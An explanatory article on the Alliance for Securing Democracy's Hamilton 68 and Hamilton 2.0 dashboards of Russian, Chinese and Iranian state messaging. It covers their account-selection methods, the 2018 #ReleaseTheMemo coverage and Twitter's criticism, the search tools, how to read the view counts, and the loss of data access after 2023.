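# Hamilton 2.0: the Alliance for Securing Democracy's dashboard of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state messaging

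## What is Hamilton 2.0, and how does it differ from Hamilton 68?

Hamilton 2.0 is a public online dashboard that gathers and summarises what the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments publish through their officials, diplomats and state media. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD), an initiative at the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, launched it in September 2019. ASD merged into the Institute for Strategic Dialogue-US in January 2026. The dashboard covers overt messaging, which a state puts out under its own name or through outlets openly tied to it, such as the Russian broadcaster RT or an embassy's Twitter account. Covert messaging hides that tie, as when staff of the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg, posed on Twitter as American voters. *A View from the Digital Trenches*, an ASD report from late 2018, also described "gray" accounts, which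 do not fake an identity but may obscure their affiliations.

ASD restricted Hamilton 2.0 to overt sources because of problems with an earlier tool, Hamilton 68, which it opened on 2 August 2017. Reuters (2017) described ASD that day as a month-old bipartisan, transatlantic project to counter Russian disinformation campaigns. ASD worked on the tool with four outside researchers: Clint Watts, a former FBI agent; J.M. Berger, a specialist in online extremism; Andrew Weisburd; and Jonathon Morgan. CJR's *How Politics Broke Content Moderation* (2024) traces the name to the Federalist paper in which Alexander Hamilton warned of foreign powers seeking influence in American politics. To flag influence campaigns as they began, ASD followed about 600 Twitter accounts, whose names it never published.

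### How Hamilton 68 worked

Berger described the procedure in August 2017 in *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*. The researchers started from three networks, each of several thousand accounts. For the first, they identified disinformation campaigns that ran in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik and mapped the users who spread them, excluding people who had merely come across a false story and passed it on. For the second, they took users who openly professed to be pro-Russian and tweeted mainly in support of Russian policy, and mapped their followers. The third consisted of accounts that appeared to use automation to boost other accounts in Russian influence operations, or to benefit from such boosting.

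Berger and Morgan then used a set of scores to cut the thousands of accounts down to 600. "Influence" measured how many interactions an account drew from others in its network, and "exposure" how many it directed at them, both weighted by the type of interaction and by follower numbers. "Engagement" was the sum of the two. "In-groupness" compared an account's interactions inside the network with those outside it, and a high score meant the account was much like the ones the researchers had begun with. Calculating this score could take months, so they trained a machine-learning algorithm to approximate it. To find bots (accounts that tweet automatically), they looked for users with far more interaction than their follower numbers would predict, such as an account with 5,000 followers that ranked among the ten most influential, alongside accounts with 100,000 or more.

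All these scores measure an account's position in a network of retweets and replies, so they don't show who owns the account or where the owner lives. A retired teacher in Ohio who shared RT stories every day, and talked mostly to others who did the same, could score very high.

ASD acknowledged this from the start. It said the list consisted of accounts that the Russian government probably controlled, "patriotic" pro-Russia users with loose or no ties to that government, and people who had picked up Russian themes from such accounts and spread them very actively, perhaps without knowing that they belonged to a pro-Russian network. The methodology gives no figure for how many of the 600 accounts were in each group, so readers had to guess the proportions.

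The dashboard pooled the tweets of all 600 accounts and ranked their hashtags, topics (words other than hashtags) and links. For each category, it listed the items tweeted most over the previous 48 hours and, separately, those with the steepest percentage rise. Berger warned that third parties had produced much of this content, "probably a majority", and that the network often shared articles to attack them. He wrote that it was therefore wrong to call the linked sites Russian propaganda.

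In 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) wrote that its researchers had "manually reviewed the final list" of 600 accounts and believed it at least 98 per cent accurate, which left up to 12 accounts that might not belong. In a January 2023 fact sheet, ASD wrote instead that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts", because it was studying networks in aggregate. Both statements can be true if the manual review was a quick sweep for noise; the only result Berger reported from it was the removal of accounts using one particular automation app. But the 98 per cent figure would then have rested mostly on how the scores had performed elsewhere, and very little on an inspection of these accounts.

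ASD kept the list secret partly because of that margin of error, as it was unwilling to name even one account wrongly. It also expected that users on a public list would change their behaviour and make the tool useless. In early 2018, in *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, ASD added that operators of exposed accounts would soon return under new names, and that it would be unethical to tie people publicly to disinformation campaigns when they might not understand their part in them. These are respectable reasons, especially the last, but the secrecy meant that no outsider except Twitter could check the list.

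### From "linked to Russian influence" to "Russian bots"

On 18 January 2018 the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee voted to let all House members read a classified memo by its staff, which alleged that the FBI had abused its surveillance powers against people around Donald Trump. Steve King, a Republican congressman, tweeted #ReleaseTheMemo the same day, and WikiLeaks and Donald Trump Jr. also used the hashtag. Within 48 hours the accounts tracked by Hamilton 68 had used it about 3,700 times, according to Mother Jones' *Sean Hannity Is Now a Favorite Weapon of Online Trolls Attacking America* (2018).

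Percentages made the event look larger than it was. A Reuters story carried by VOA reported a rise of 315,500 per cent in roughly a day, but a hashtag that goes from one use to 3,156 has risen by that much, so the figure shows little except that the hashtag was new. The Daily Beast's *Source: Twitter Pins #ReleaseTheMemo on Republicans, Not Russia* gives only a rough indication of the total traffic. It quoted a post from a pro-Trump Reddit forum that urged users to reach a million tweets and said they were halfway there. If that claim was roughly right, the monitored accounts had supplied less than one per cent of the traffic.

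ASD analyst Bret Schafer told LoBianco and O'Brien (2018), in *On Russian robots and the secret memo*, that he had never seen so much activity behind a single hashtag, but he also said, "My guess is this started organically." News coverage conveyed his excitement more than his caution. Reuters opened with "Kremlin-controlled Twitter accounts" and listed the kinds of user that ASD actually followed only further down. RFE/RL's *Russian Trolls Found Amplifying U.S. Republican Charge Against FBI* reported that ASD attributed all 600 accounts to Kremlin control, which ASD's methodology expressly denied. NBC's headline referred to "Russian bots, trolls".

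Politicians then relied on the news stories, and in under a week they were describing a count of hashtags in a mixed sample as an act by a foreign state. On 23 January Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff, the senior Democrats on the Senate Judiciary and House Intelligence committees, wrote to the heads of Twitter and Facebook. Citing NBC, Reuters, Business Insider and The Hill, Feinstein and Schiff (2018) wrote that, if the reports were accurate, the country was witnessing an "ongoing attack by the Russian government". The accompanying press release, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Feinstein, Schiff Request Twitter and Facebook Conduct Investigation of Russian Bot Activity* (2018), referred to "Russian bots and trolls", a phrase that appears in the letter only in the title of NBC's story. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Sheldon Whitehouse wrote to Twitter on the same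 day, citing a Newsweek story about "Russian Bots". They accused "Russian agents" of having manipulated innocent Americans, in a letter that the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal published with *Blumenthal and Whitehouse Call on Twitter to Inform All Users Who Interacted* (2018).

On 24 January, the national-security blog emptywheel objected in *The Gizmo™* (2018) that the dashboard showed correlated traffic, selected by unpublished criteria, and could not show what had caused a hashtag to spread. The post also pointed out that the demand to Facebook had no basis in the dashboard, which did not track Facebook.

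The Hill reported that Twitter replied to Congress that it had found no "significant activity connected to Russia" among tweets posting original content to the hashtag. The finding came from a preliminary analysis of geographical data, according to The Fiscal Times' *Democrats press Facebook, Twitter again to probe Russia links to Republican memo*. In a second letter, on 31 January, Feinstein and Schiff (2018) objected that original content was beside the point because the dashboard had registered accounts amplifying other people's posts. They were right about that, and they quoted the dashboard's caveat that Russian operatives had not necessarily created the content, but then wrote of "Kremlin-linked trolls and bots".

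ASD bears some of the blame for the phrase "bots and trolls". In its early-2018 guidance, ASD insisted that the dashboard "does not 'track bots'", yet the original page had a section headed "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls", which Taibbi quotes in Racket News' *Hamilton 68*. A reporter who wrote "bots and trolls" in January 2018 was copying ASD's own label. Around this time, Watts told BuzzFeed that he was not "convinced on this bot thing" and thought the narrative "overdone", as quoted in FPRI's *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Quoted in the Nation* (2018).

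### Twitter's objection

Hamilton 68 got its data through Twitter's API, which lets outside software collect posts in bulk. In late 2017, Twitter's staff used the record of Hamilton 68's requests to reconstruct the secret list. This became public only in January 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi published staff emails as part of the Twitter Files, internal documents that Elon Musk released after buying the company.

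Taibbi reported in Racket News' *Move Over, Jayson Blair* that the reconstructed list had 644 accounts. Only 36 were registered in Russia, and 86 per cent of the list was English-language. Taibbi later told the interviewer Chris Hedges in Consortium News that many of the 36 were official accounts of RT, Sputnik or Russian embassies. Between a fifth and a third of the full list were spammy or nearly dead accounts with little reach. Most of the others belonged to real people in the United States, Canada and Britain, including a Chicago lawyer, the editor of Consortium News and a British satirist. Nick Pickles, a Twitter policy chief, could not recall the satirist ever tweeting about Russia.

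Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of Trust and Safety, thought the selection of accounts was "seemingly quite arbitrary" and tilted towards Trump supporters. He wrote that any conclusion drawn from the dashboard would "take conversations in conservative circles on Twitter and accuse them of being Russian". Roth wanted to tell ASD that Twitter would publish the list if ASD did not. Colleagues advised against a public fight, and Twitter only steered reporters and Senate staff away from the story in private. Taibbi's *THREAD: Twitter Files #14* quotes Roth as saying he had checked the accounts behind the first 50 #ReleaseTheMemo tweets and found no sign of Russian affiliation in any.

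The emails seriously undermine the dashboard, though less than Taibbi claimed. The small number of accounts registered in Russia proves little by itself, since ASD never claimed that most of the accounts were there and covert operators try to look foreign. The first 50 tweets can show who started a hashtag but not who amplified it later. More importantly, Twitter, by Taibbi's account, checked the accounts for spam, fakery and automation, whereas ASD had selected them for their closeness to networks promoting Russian themes. Nobody has published a test of the list against that criterion. Including a satirist who never mentioned Russia would be a clear failure of the method, but one executive's recollection about one account is not enough to calculate an error rate.

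The emails establish that headlines about Russian bots were based on a list made up largely of real Westerners, and that Twitter's staff knew it. Taibbi went further and called the project "a scam". Supporting that claim would require evidence that ASD knew its list was worthless, which the emails do not contain because they were written by people at another organisation.

### ASD's reply

Taibbi had asked ASD and the German Marshall Fund for comment before publication and received no answer, according to Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*. ASD then published its fact sheet, which addresses seven claims one by one.

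ASD responded to the charge that it had picked accounts as "Russian bots" by saying that it had selected networks for their engagement with Russian content, and that an algorithm had then chosen the most influential members. Genuine Americans could therefore appear on the list without anyone having judged them to be Russian. ASD added that some of Taibbi's "ordinary" people had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media regularly retweeted. This answers the charge as worded but not Roth's complaint, because ASD conceded that nobody had verified all the individuals whose tweets went out under the heading of bots and trolls.

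The answer on #ReleaseTheMemo is the strongest. About a year after the campaign, Twitter released data containing more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts it had tied to foreign information operations, including the Internet Research Agency. This contradicts Taibbi's claim of a "total lack of evidence". ASD's year-one report quotes one of the agency's fake conservatives using the hashtag on 29 January 2018, and a fake left-wing activist mocked the memo a few days later. But ASD did not show that these accounts were among the 600 it tracked, so the data support its suspicion more than they support the reliability of its dashboard. ASD also said that Russian-linked accounts were probably "a very, very small percentage" of those using the hashtag, which is close to what Twitter had been telling Congress.

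ASD denied that the tool had portrayed conservative talk as Russian, saying that "almost every day" the leading hashtags and phrases concerned Ukraine, Russia and Syria. But according to its own year-one report, though Ukraine and Syria were among the five most-discussed topics over the year, they rarely came first on any single day, and most accounts in the network targeted conservative supporters of the president. Roth was worried about those daily domestic topics because reporters wrote about them.

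ASD was accused of deceiving reporters. It replied that it had talked to almost everyone who asked and had disputed false stories, including one about a hashtag supporting the television host Laura Ingraham. Evidence from the time supports this. In an April 2018 article by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, Schafer complained that most reports on a single trending topic were "losing the forest for the trees". This is a fair defence against the charge of deceit but a weaker one against negligence, because ASD kept the dashboard running for months after it knew how people were reading it.

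ASD also disputed that Twitter's staff had called the network a "scam", and recalled "very frank and ultimately constructive debates" with Roth's team. In Taibbi's main article, "scam" is Taibbi's own word and Roth's was "bullshit", so the correction does little to help ASD. In response to the claim that the tool had smeared Tulsi Gabbard's presidential campaign, ASD said it had closed the dashboard almost two years before the 2020 primaries. The gap was nearer 14 months, but the dashboard had indeed closed before Gabbard entered the race in January 2019. ASD answered the charge of running a "McCarthyite blacklist" by saying it had never shared the names in any way that could have served to silence anyone, and Taibbi gave no example of it doing so. This reply does not address the complaint of the people on the list that journalists had used their opinions, in bulk and without their knowledge,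 as evidence of a Russian operation.

### Why ASD replaced it

ASD retired Hamilton 68 in December 2018. In its fact sheet, it cited its conversations with Twitter, Twitter's decision to release data on Internet Research Agency accounts, and ASD's own shift towards overt messaging. Suspensions, manual removals and ordinary attrition had also reduced the sample's activity over the first year. Schafer later told CJR more bluntly that "Russian linked" had been "an imperfect catchall". Schafer still regarded Roth's objection as "a strawman argument", but said ASD "couldn't overcome this misperception".

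According to the fact sheet, the talks with Twitter also shaped parts of Hamilton 2.0, especially the decision to follow only overt, attributable accounts, which allowed ASD to be more open about whom it was monitoring. The claim is plausible, since the new design removes what Roth had objected to, but it comes only from ASD and dates from 2023. In its 2019 launch release, ASD did not mention Twitter's criticism and presented the change as a matter of research, with Watts speaking of "going straight to the source".

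The first version of Hamilton 2.0 covered only Russia, with more than 140 diplomatic and media accounts on Twitter, so the figure of 600 applies only to Hamilton 68. ASD later added China, Iran and more platforms. The *Hamilton 2.0 Dashboard* page by Atlas Public Policy, which built the tool, lists Telegram, Facebook and Instagram, and ASD's fuller list also includes TikTok. The dashboard could still be misread, because a state outlet may mention or share anybody. ASD therefore warned on the dashboard that it would be incorrect, without further analysis, to label anyone who appears there as connected to state-backed propaganda.

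| | Hamilton 68 (2017–2018) | Hamilton 2.0 (from 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tracked | Pooled output of about 600 Twitter accounts | Output of official and state-media accounts, channels and websites |
| Selection rule | Algorithmic scores for closeness to networks promoting Russian themes | Direct attribution to a government or its media |
| Disclosure of accounts | Secret | Open |
| Countries | Russia | Russia at launch; China and Iran later |
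| Platforms | Twitter | Twitter, YouTube, RT broadcasts and state news sites at launch; Telegram, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok later |
| Inference permitted | Accounts in this sample are pushing a theme; who runs them, who started the theme and how far it spread remain unknown | A government or its media published this message; the people, sites and hashtags in it need have no tie to that government |

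## How does the dashboard choose accounts and process their messages?

ASD included an account in Hamilton 2.0 if the account mainly addressed people abroad and ASD could attribute it directly to the Russian, Chinese or Iranian government or to one of its news and information channels. When ASD relaunched the dashboard in late 2023, it followed more than 1,300 accounts, channels and pages. These belonged to embassies, consulates, foreign ministries, ambassadors, "key government figures" and international media outlets, along with the outlets' programmes, affiliated channels and leading staff.

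Embassy accounts are easy to identify because an embassy normally links to them from its own website. Staff accounts are harder to classify because a presenter at RT, for example, may use one personal account for the channel's stories, private jokes and football. Once ASD had added that account, all of its posts would count as Russian output. But ASD published the names of the tracked accounts with its methodology, which it had refused to do for Hamilton 68, so outsiders can at least dispute a particular inclusion.

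The condition about foreign audiences excludes most of what the three governments tell their own citizens, such as the channel of a Russian regional governor or the evening news of a Chinese provincial broadcaster. ASD wrote that the accounts it tracks "primarily" target foreigners, but its 2023 announcement also reports on the Telegram channels of RIA Novosti, a Russian-language news agency, and Zvezda, the Russian Defence Ministry's broadcaster, which both have large audiences in Russia. Readers who treat the dashboard's totals as a measure of messaging aimed abroad will therefore probably overestimate it.

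Hamilton 2.0 does not include covert accounts, however many people read them, or private sympathisers such as the retired teacher in Ohio who could have scored very high on Hamilton 68.

The rule also doesn't cover copies of state media articles. In May 2024, ASD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the University of Amsterdam documented roughly 400 web domains, some posing as local news sites, that had published identical or nearly identical copies of RT articles. Hamilton 2.0 holds the RT originals, but ASD had to pair it with a second tool to look for further copies.

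ASD made one deliberate exception to its rule by including a small collection of global media Twitter accounts for comparison, and these were still on the dashboard in 2023. The comparison is useful because state outlets also report ordinary news. If a fifth of RT's tweets in some week concern an American bank failure, RT may be campaigning against American banks, or it may be giving the story as much coverage as other newsrooms.

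### From a post to a ranking

Suppose the Russian embassy in Madrid posts a paragraph in Spanish on Telegram, blaming Western sanctions for a grain shortage in Egypt. Atlas Public Policy built the dashboard and manages its data collection. Atlas (2023) wrote that new data arrived several times a day, so the post should reach the system within hours, along with its date, author, and counts of views and reactions. Those counts keep rising after publication, so the recorded figures depend on when the software last read them.

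Software then translates the text into English, though a user can click on the post to see the Spanish. Natural language processing (the automated analysis of ordinary text) and other machine-learning tools then extract what ASD called "key information". For the rankings, this is chiefly the topics and countries in a message, here perhaps sanctions, grain and Egypt. Topic counts include messages regardless of which side they take, so if a Chinese diplomat replied the next day that sanctions had nothing to do with the shortage, the reply would add to the same tallies.

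Atlas assembles the results in a single relational database with Debunk.eu, a Lithuanian organisation. Debunk.eu's software for monitoring disinformation had been part of the Russian section from early on. The database stores different kinds of record, such as posts and accounts, in separate tables linked by shared identifiers. An analyst can then find every message about Egypt by a Chinese diplomat in a given month without searching each platform separately.

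The dashboard produces its rankings from this database. In its launch release, ASD listed the most active accounts, the most popular tweets and hashtags, the most discussed topics and countries, and the articles with the most shares on Facebook. Only a ranking by popularity takes readers' response into account. The embassy's post adds one to the embassy's output and one to the mentions of Egypt, whether ten people read it or ten thousand, so an embassy that posts fifty times a day to almost nobody can lead the table of active accounts.

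VidRovr, a video-analysis company, monitored state-sponsored YouTube accounts and live broadcast feeds for the dashboard, according to Social Starts' *Vidrovr System Used to Monitor State-Sponsored Messaging About Coronavirus*. At launch, ASD offered summaries of the daily news segments on RT's English-language television. When ASD added China in March 2020, it also offered summaries for the YouTube channels of two Chinese state broadcasters, CGTN America and CCTV+, and engagement figures for each video.

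ASD's release on the addition of Iran, later in 2020, still listed VidRovr as a partner. Atlas's description from November 2023 mentions only Debunk.eu, so VidRovr may have dropped out by then. Neither ASD's three releases nor Atlas's description names the partner whose software did the translation or topic extraction.

On the dashboard's page, ASD described these automated tools as "highly accurate" but acknowledged that they were imperfect, and it gave no error rate. The error rate matters most when comparing countries. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over thousands of posts, but translation software tends to repeat its mistakes. If the software handles Spanish better than Persian, or confuses the American state of Georgia with the country, an apparent difference between Russian and Iranian output may come partly from the software. ASD urged everyone reporting on the dashboard to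 confirm findings with its staff first. This is sensible advice for a journalist on a deadline, but it leaves the checking to the organisation that made the tool. Reading a sample of the original posts behind a number takes longer but provides an independent check.

ASD did disclose one specific fault on an early version of its search page. For quote tweets, in which a user reposts someone else's tweet with a comment, the page displayed the likes and retweets of the original tweet. If an embassy quoted a president's tweet to mock it, and the president's tweet had 90,000 likes, the embassy's tweet would have seemed to have 90,000 likes too. ASD's later list of known issues no longer includes the fault.

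### Searching the collected posts

The rankings give totals, and users can find the posts behind them with Social Data Search, ASD's companion search engine. From April 2025, the dashboard displayed only the past 30 days, while the search engine covered two years.

A researcher looking for posts like the embassy's could type `grain + sanction* -Iran`. The plus sign means "and". The asterisk stands for any ending, so "sanctions" and "sanctioned" match too. The minus sign removes posts that contain "Iran", because the search would otherwise return many complaints about the sanctions on that country. Users have to learn these symbols because the search engine does not support the words AND, OR and NOT, according to ASD's instructions.

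The query would still return a long post that mentions grain in its first line and sanctions in its last. Searching for `"grain sanctions"~5` would return only posts with five or fewer words between the two terms. After a single word, the tilde finds similar spellings instead, so `Zelensky~` should also match "Zelenskyy". This helps with names from other alphabets, but it can also return unrelated words. ASD gives the example of `blue~`, which also returns "glue".

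A search can miss relevant posts because of how they were translated. The usual Spanish word for grain in trade news is *cereales*, and if the software rendered it as "cereals", a search for "grain" would miss the embassy's post. A vertical bar means "or", so `grain | cereals` would find both. ASD does not explain in its instructions whether the engine applies the bar or the plus sign first when a query contains both, so it is safer to run `cereals + sanction* -Iran` as a second search and remove the duplicates.

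The same term can also produce different totals in the search engine and on the dashboard. ASD said the two tools process search terms differently, update on different schedules and search different fields. Social Data Search looks through usernames, hashtags, countries and other text fields, while the dashboard's tweet search covered the text of the tweet. A search for "Iran" may therefore count a greeting from an account with "Iran" in its name, even if the greeting never mentions the country. Likewise, the `-Iran` in the query above may exclude posts that the researcher wanted to keep.

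ASD expected the differences to be minor in general, which is plausible for a word like "grain" but less so for the name of a country. Users will also get very different totals if they compare the dashboard's 30 days with the search engine's two years. The engine also held material from ASD's other dashboards, including one on a German election, so totals can differ unless the user restricts the search to a particular dashboard by adding a field such as `product:"German Election"`. A published count is of little use to other researchers unless it comes with the name of the tool, the exact query, the filters and the dates.

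### What 78 million views amount to

ASD's announcement from late 2023 contains a set of figures that can serve as an exercise. Over 31 days, the roughly 200 Russian government accounts that ASD followed on Telegram posted more than 13,000 times. Their posts drew more than 78 million views and two million reactions (the emoji with which Telegram users respond to a post). The averages are:

- 13,000 posts ÷ 200 accounts = 65 posts per account, or about two a day
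- 78,000,000 views ÷ 13,000 posts = 6,000 views per post
- 78,000,000 views ÷ 2,000,000 reactions = 39 views for every reaction

The results are rough because all the inputs are rounded. More importantly, the typical account is probably very different from the average. ASD noted that the Russian Defence Ministry's channel ranked first in the group in posts, subscribers, views, forwards and reactions. It did not publish the ministry's share, but an invented one illustrates the effect. If the ministry had posted 1,000 times and drawn half of all the views, its posts would have averaged 39,000 views each. The other 12,000 posts would have shared the remaining 39 million, or 3,250 each. If a few of the other 199 channels were also popular, an ordinary consulate would average far fewer, perhaps a few hundred views per post. The median, the value with half the posts above it and half below, would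 describe the group better, but nobody can calculate it from totals.

The result also depends on which accounts are in the group. ASD classed RIA Novosti as state media and counted it separately from the 200 government accounts. That channel alone had over a billion views on Telegram in about the same month, some 13 times as many as the government accounts combined. Including it would have made the total for "Russian accounts on Telegram" much higher.

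The 78 million figure counts views rather than people, so a subscriber who opens twenty posts adds twenty views. About 100,000 people who each looked at 25 posts a day could produce that total in a month, and so could several million people who each looked at a handful. The figure also doesn't show whether a reader is in Russia or Brazil, or is an analyst who monitors the channel for work. The Defence Ministry probably has a large Russian readership, since it posts updates on the war in Ukraine. Reactions don't reliably measure approval either, because they include angry and mocking emoji.

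### What the counts can support

Hamilton 2.0 gives good evidence of what a government or its media published, when, on which platform and how often. A researcher who quotes a post by the Chinese foreign ministry does not have to argue about who was behind it. The engagement figures are a rough measure of response. ASD wrote that the dashboard "provides the questions, not the answers" and described the data as a starting point.

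The dashboard leaves some questions open, including whether the messages persuaded anyone. To find out, a researcher would need to know what people believed before and after they saw a message, and compare them with similar people who had not seen it. Counts of views or shares cannot replace that comparison, because people may share a post that they already agreed with or found ridiculous.

Coordination is harder to judge, since the dashboard records behaviour that resembles it. When ASD added Iran, its analyst Bret Schafer said the first data showed "circular amplification" among the three countries' networks, and the release cited Chinese diplomats retweeting RT segments. But a diplomat who sees a clip that embarrasses Washington has reason enough to share it without instructions from Beijing or an understanding with Moscow. Evidence for coordination would have to come from elsewhere, such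 as a leaked plan or a cooperation agreement between broadcasters. Identical wording on many accounts within minutes would also suggest coordination, though one ministry's accounts may simply be copying the same press release.

ASD's most emphatic warning is against labelling people as connected to state propaganda because state accounts mention or retweet them. The warning has the word "INCORRECT" in capitals. In the newest version, ASD added the example "such as an account being retweeted" and asked for further evidence as well as further analysis. The example addresses the most likely mistake. If RT retweets a teacher in Ohio, the teacher's name can appear in Hamilton 2.0 even though ASD never selected the account. Payment, employment or instructions from RT would be evidence of a tie, but a retweet alone is not, because RT chose to make it and the teacher may not even know about it.

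## What has the dashboard covered since 2019, and does it still run?

Hamilton 2.0 expanded its coverage from one country to three in its first year, lost its main source of data in July 2023 and then moved to other platforms. Its page was still online in July 2026, half a year after ASD merged into the Institute for Strategic Dialogue-US (ISD-US). It is uncertain whether the dashboard still receives new posts, because neither organisation appears to have addressed the question publicly since the merger.

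### From 140 accounts to 1,300

At each stage ASD announced how many accounts it followed.

| Stage | Social media | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, September 2019 | More than 140 Twitter accounts; YouTube channels of RT America and RT UK | Four state news websites; RT's television news |
| China, 30 March 2020 | More than 150 Twitter accounts; YouTube channels of CGTN America and CCTV+ | Five state news websites; statements by China's mission to the United Nations |
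| Iran, probably June 2020 | More than 200 Twitter accounts | Three state news websites |
| Redesign, late 2023 | More than 1,300 accounts, channels and pages for the three countries together, without X | State media and government websites |

ASD most likely added Iran in June 2020, though the exact day is unclear. In its release, ASD treats the protests over the killing of George Floyd on 25 May as the latest news. The redesign appeared in late October or November 2023, since ASD quoted figures up to 24 October and Atlas Public Policy described the new version in November.

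The first and last figures in the table count different things, so the ninefold difference between them does not measure growth in the number of institutions covered. In 2019 the Russian embassy in Madrid would have counted once, for its Twitter account. In late 2023 it would have counted three times if it had a Telegram channel, a Facebook page and an Instagram account, but its X account would not have counted. The total no longer included any Twitter accounts, of which there had been about 490 by mid-2020. The number of embassies, ministries and broadcasters covered may therefore have grown far less than ninefold. ASD did not give that number in its announcement or make clear whether the 1,300 entries included state websites, which it had earlier counted separately.

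A longer list of accounts doesn't mean a larger operation, either. Iran had the most Twitter accounts of the three countries when it was added to the dashboard, but ASD's Middle East fellow, Ariane Tabatabai, said in the same release that Iranian influence operations were more limited than Russia's or China's in breadth, scope and sophistication. A foreign ministry that tells every consulate to join Twitter can add dozens of accounts to the list without gaining many readers.

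Comparisons over time have a similar problem. ASD's Chinese data begin in November 2019 and its Iranian data in January 2020, so a comparison of all three countries on Twitter can cover at most the three and a half years up to July 2023. The number of accounts also changed. China's diplomats opened more than 40 Twitter accounts between September and December 2019, about as many as they had before April of that year. If Chinese output rose in the following months, the new accounts might explain the whole increase. A researcher could avoid this by following a fixed set of accounts.

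### What ASD lost with Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022 and announced that the company would charge for its API. According to CJR, the price was tens of thousands of dollars a month, more than ASD and most other nonprofits and academic institutions could afford. On 13 July 2023, Twitter ended the dashboard's access. For about the next three months, Atlas Public Policy's dashboard displayed old tweets alongside new content from state websites.

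Twitter had supplied most of the several million data points that ASD had collected since 2019, and Schafer called it Hamilton's "best source of data". ASD's analysts could still read the latest posts on an ambassador's profile, but they could no longer collect posts in bulk. They needed bulk collection to find out which hashtags hundreds of accounts had used in a week or how often Chinese diplomats had retweeted RT. If an ambassador deleted a post before an analyst saw it, ASD would have no copy.

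The loss particularly affected work on China, whose diplomats preferred X to reach foreign audiences. "It really leaves our China analyst in the dark," Schafer told CJR in 2024. The platforms ASD added in the redesign could not fill this gap, because China presented itself differently on them. In late 2023, ASD observed that the most popular Chinese state media posts on Facebook were about topics such as food tourism and cultural festivals, in contrast to the often confrontational messages on X. If a researcher combined tweets from before July 2023 with later Facebook posts, Chinese messaging would appear to have softened even if no diplomat had changed tone.

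The global media accounts that ASD kept for comparison were also on Twitter, so their data stopped on the same day. ASD did not mention a replacement when it announced the redesign.

YouTube coverage shrank because YouTube had banned Russian and Iranian state media by late 2023, which limited what either country could publish there. A fall in RT videos after the ban therefore reflects RT's loss of access to viewers. New tweets disappeared from the dashboard only because ASD lost access to Twitter's data, while the diplomats went on posting.

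### CrowdTangle and the cost of storage

ASD relied on CrowdTangle, a research tool owned by Meta, for Facebook and Instagram data. Meta announced that it would close the tool and offer a replacement only to approved researchers. Restricted access may suit a university study better than a dashboard open to anyone. In June 2024, Schafer told CJR that he might have to stop running Hamilton altogether when CrowdTangle closed.

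Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024. According to ASD's *Social Data Search*, this ended the collection of new Facebook and Instagram posts. In ASD's figures from the previous autumn, Chinese state media had published all ten of the most viewed Facebook posts among the monitored pages, and Iran had more accounts on Instagram than on Facebook and Telegram combined. Russia favoured Telegram, which Meta's decision didn't affect. Unless ASD found another supplier, its coverage would have been much better for Russia than for China or Iran. It would still have missed Facebook and Instagram posts by RT en Español, one of the few Russian outlets still thriving on those platforms.

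The shutdown Schafer feared did not happen. In November 2024, ASD's weekly newsletter, *Securing Democracy Dispatch*, still had a "Hamilton 2.0 Analysis" section on that week's Russian and Chinese messaging. But money remained a problem. When ASD cut the display to 30 days on 1 April 2025, it cited the increased cost of operating the dashboard. Social Data Search covered two years, and Atlas Public Policy's dashboard directed users who wanted older data to ASD, which could supply data up to five years old.

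With 30 days of data, a reader can see what Russian outlets are saying about an election this month but cannot compare it with what they said about the previous one. The search engine allows some longer comparisons, though a researcher has to run the queries and count the results. In April 2025, even the five-year limit, taken literally, reached back only to April 2020, so it already excluded China's messages from the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, which ASD had collected.

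If ASD applied the two-year limit strictly, the last tweets collected before the API closed would have left the search engine in July 2025, and the last Facebook and Instagram posts from CrowdTangle in August 2026. But ASD also promised on the search page to keep all of these posts as an archive. It may have exempted them from the limit, but it did not explain how the two statements fit together. If a search for 2022 returns no results, the engine may no longer hold posts from that year, so the result doesn't show that the accounts posted nothing.

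### The House inquiry

ASD also came under political pressure while it was losing access to data. In January 2023, House Republicans set up a subcommittee to investigate the alleged "weaponization" of the federal government against conservatives. Its chair, Jim Jordan, wrote to research organisations in early March. The recipients included the German Marshall Fund, where ASD was based, as well as Stanford, Clemson and the University of Washington, according to Bernstein's (2023) ProPublica report, *Jim Jordan Issues Information Requests to Universities Researching Disinformation*.

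Jordan asked for documents and information going back to January 2015, two and a half years before ASD existed. The request covered any employee's, contractor's or agent's dealings with the federal government or social media companies about content moderation. He wrote that the committee was examining whether such organisations had "played a role in this censorship regime" by advising on misinformation. Hamilton 2.0 collects posts and cannot remove them, although its makers could have discussed moderation with a platform.

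There is no evidence that the dashboard lost any data because of the inquiry. Twitter ended free access for researchers in general, and Meta closed CrowdTangle to everyone. The inquiry's effects were more likely indirect. Searching eight years of correspondence takes staff time, and CJR reported that the dispute had hampered research and that the Stanford researcher Renée DiResta no longer had anyone at X to ask about a suspected Iranian account. Schafer told CJR that there was "a fair conversation to have" about limits on the government's communication with platforms, but suspected that people would react differently if the other party were in office.

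### Did collection from X and Meta resume?

ASD has given conflicting accounts of what the dashboard collected in 2025. It says on the search page that no new data were arriving from X, Facebook or Instagram. But on a 2025 version of the dashboard page, it lists all three as sources, along with TikTok, and invites users to click on a tab for each.

X may be listed because the dashboard page includes every platform for which ASD held any data, old or new. But the dashboard displays only 30 days of data, so if collection from X had ended in July 2023, the X tab would have had nothing to display in 2025. ASD had also left X off its list of sources in late 2023, so somebody later put it back. TikTok appears in neither description of the late-2023 version, so ASD must have revised the list after that.

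It is therefore more likely that ASD found another way to collect at least some of these posts and did not update the search page, where the latest dated event is the closure of CrowdTangle. New payments for data could explain the cost increase, but higher storage or software bills could explain it equally well. ASD does not appear to have announced a new supplier or said when collection resumed.

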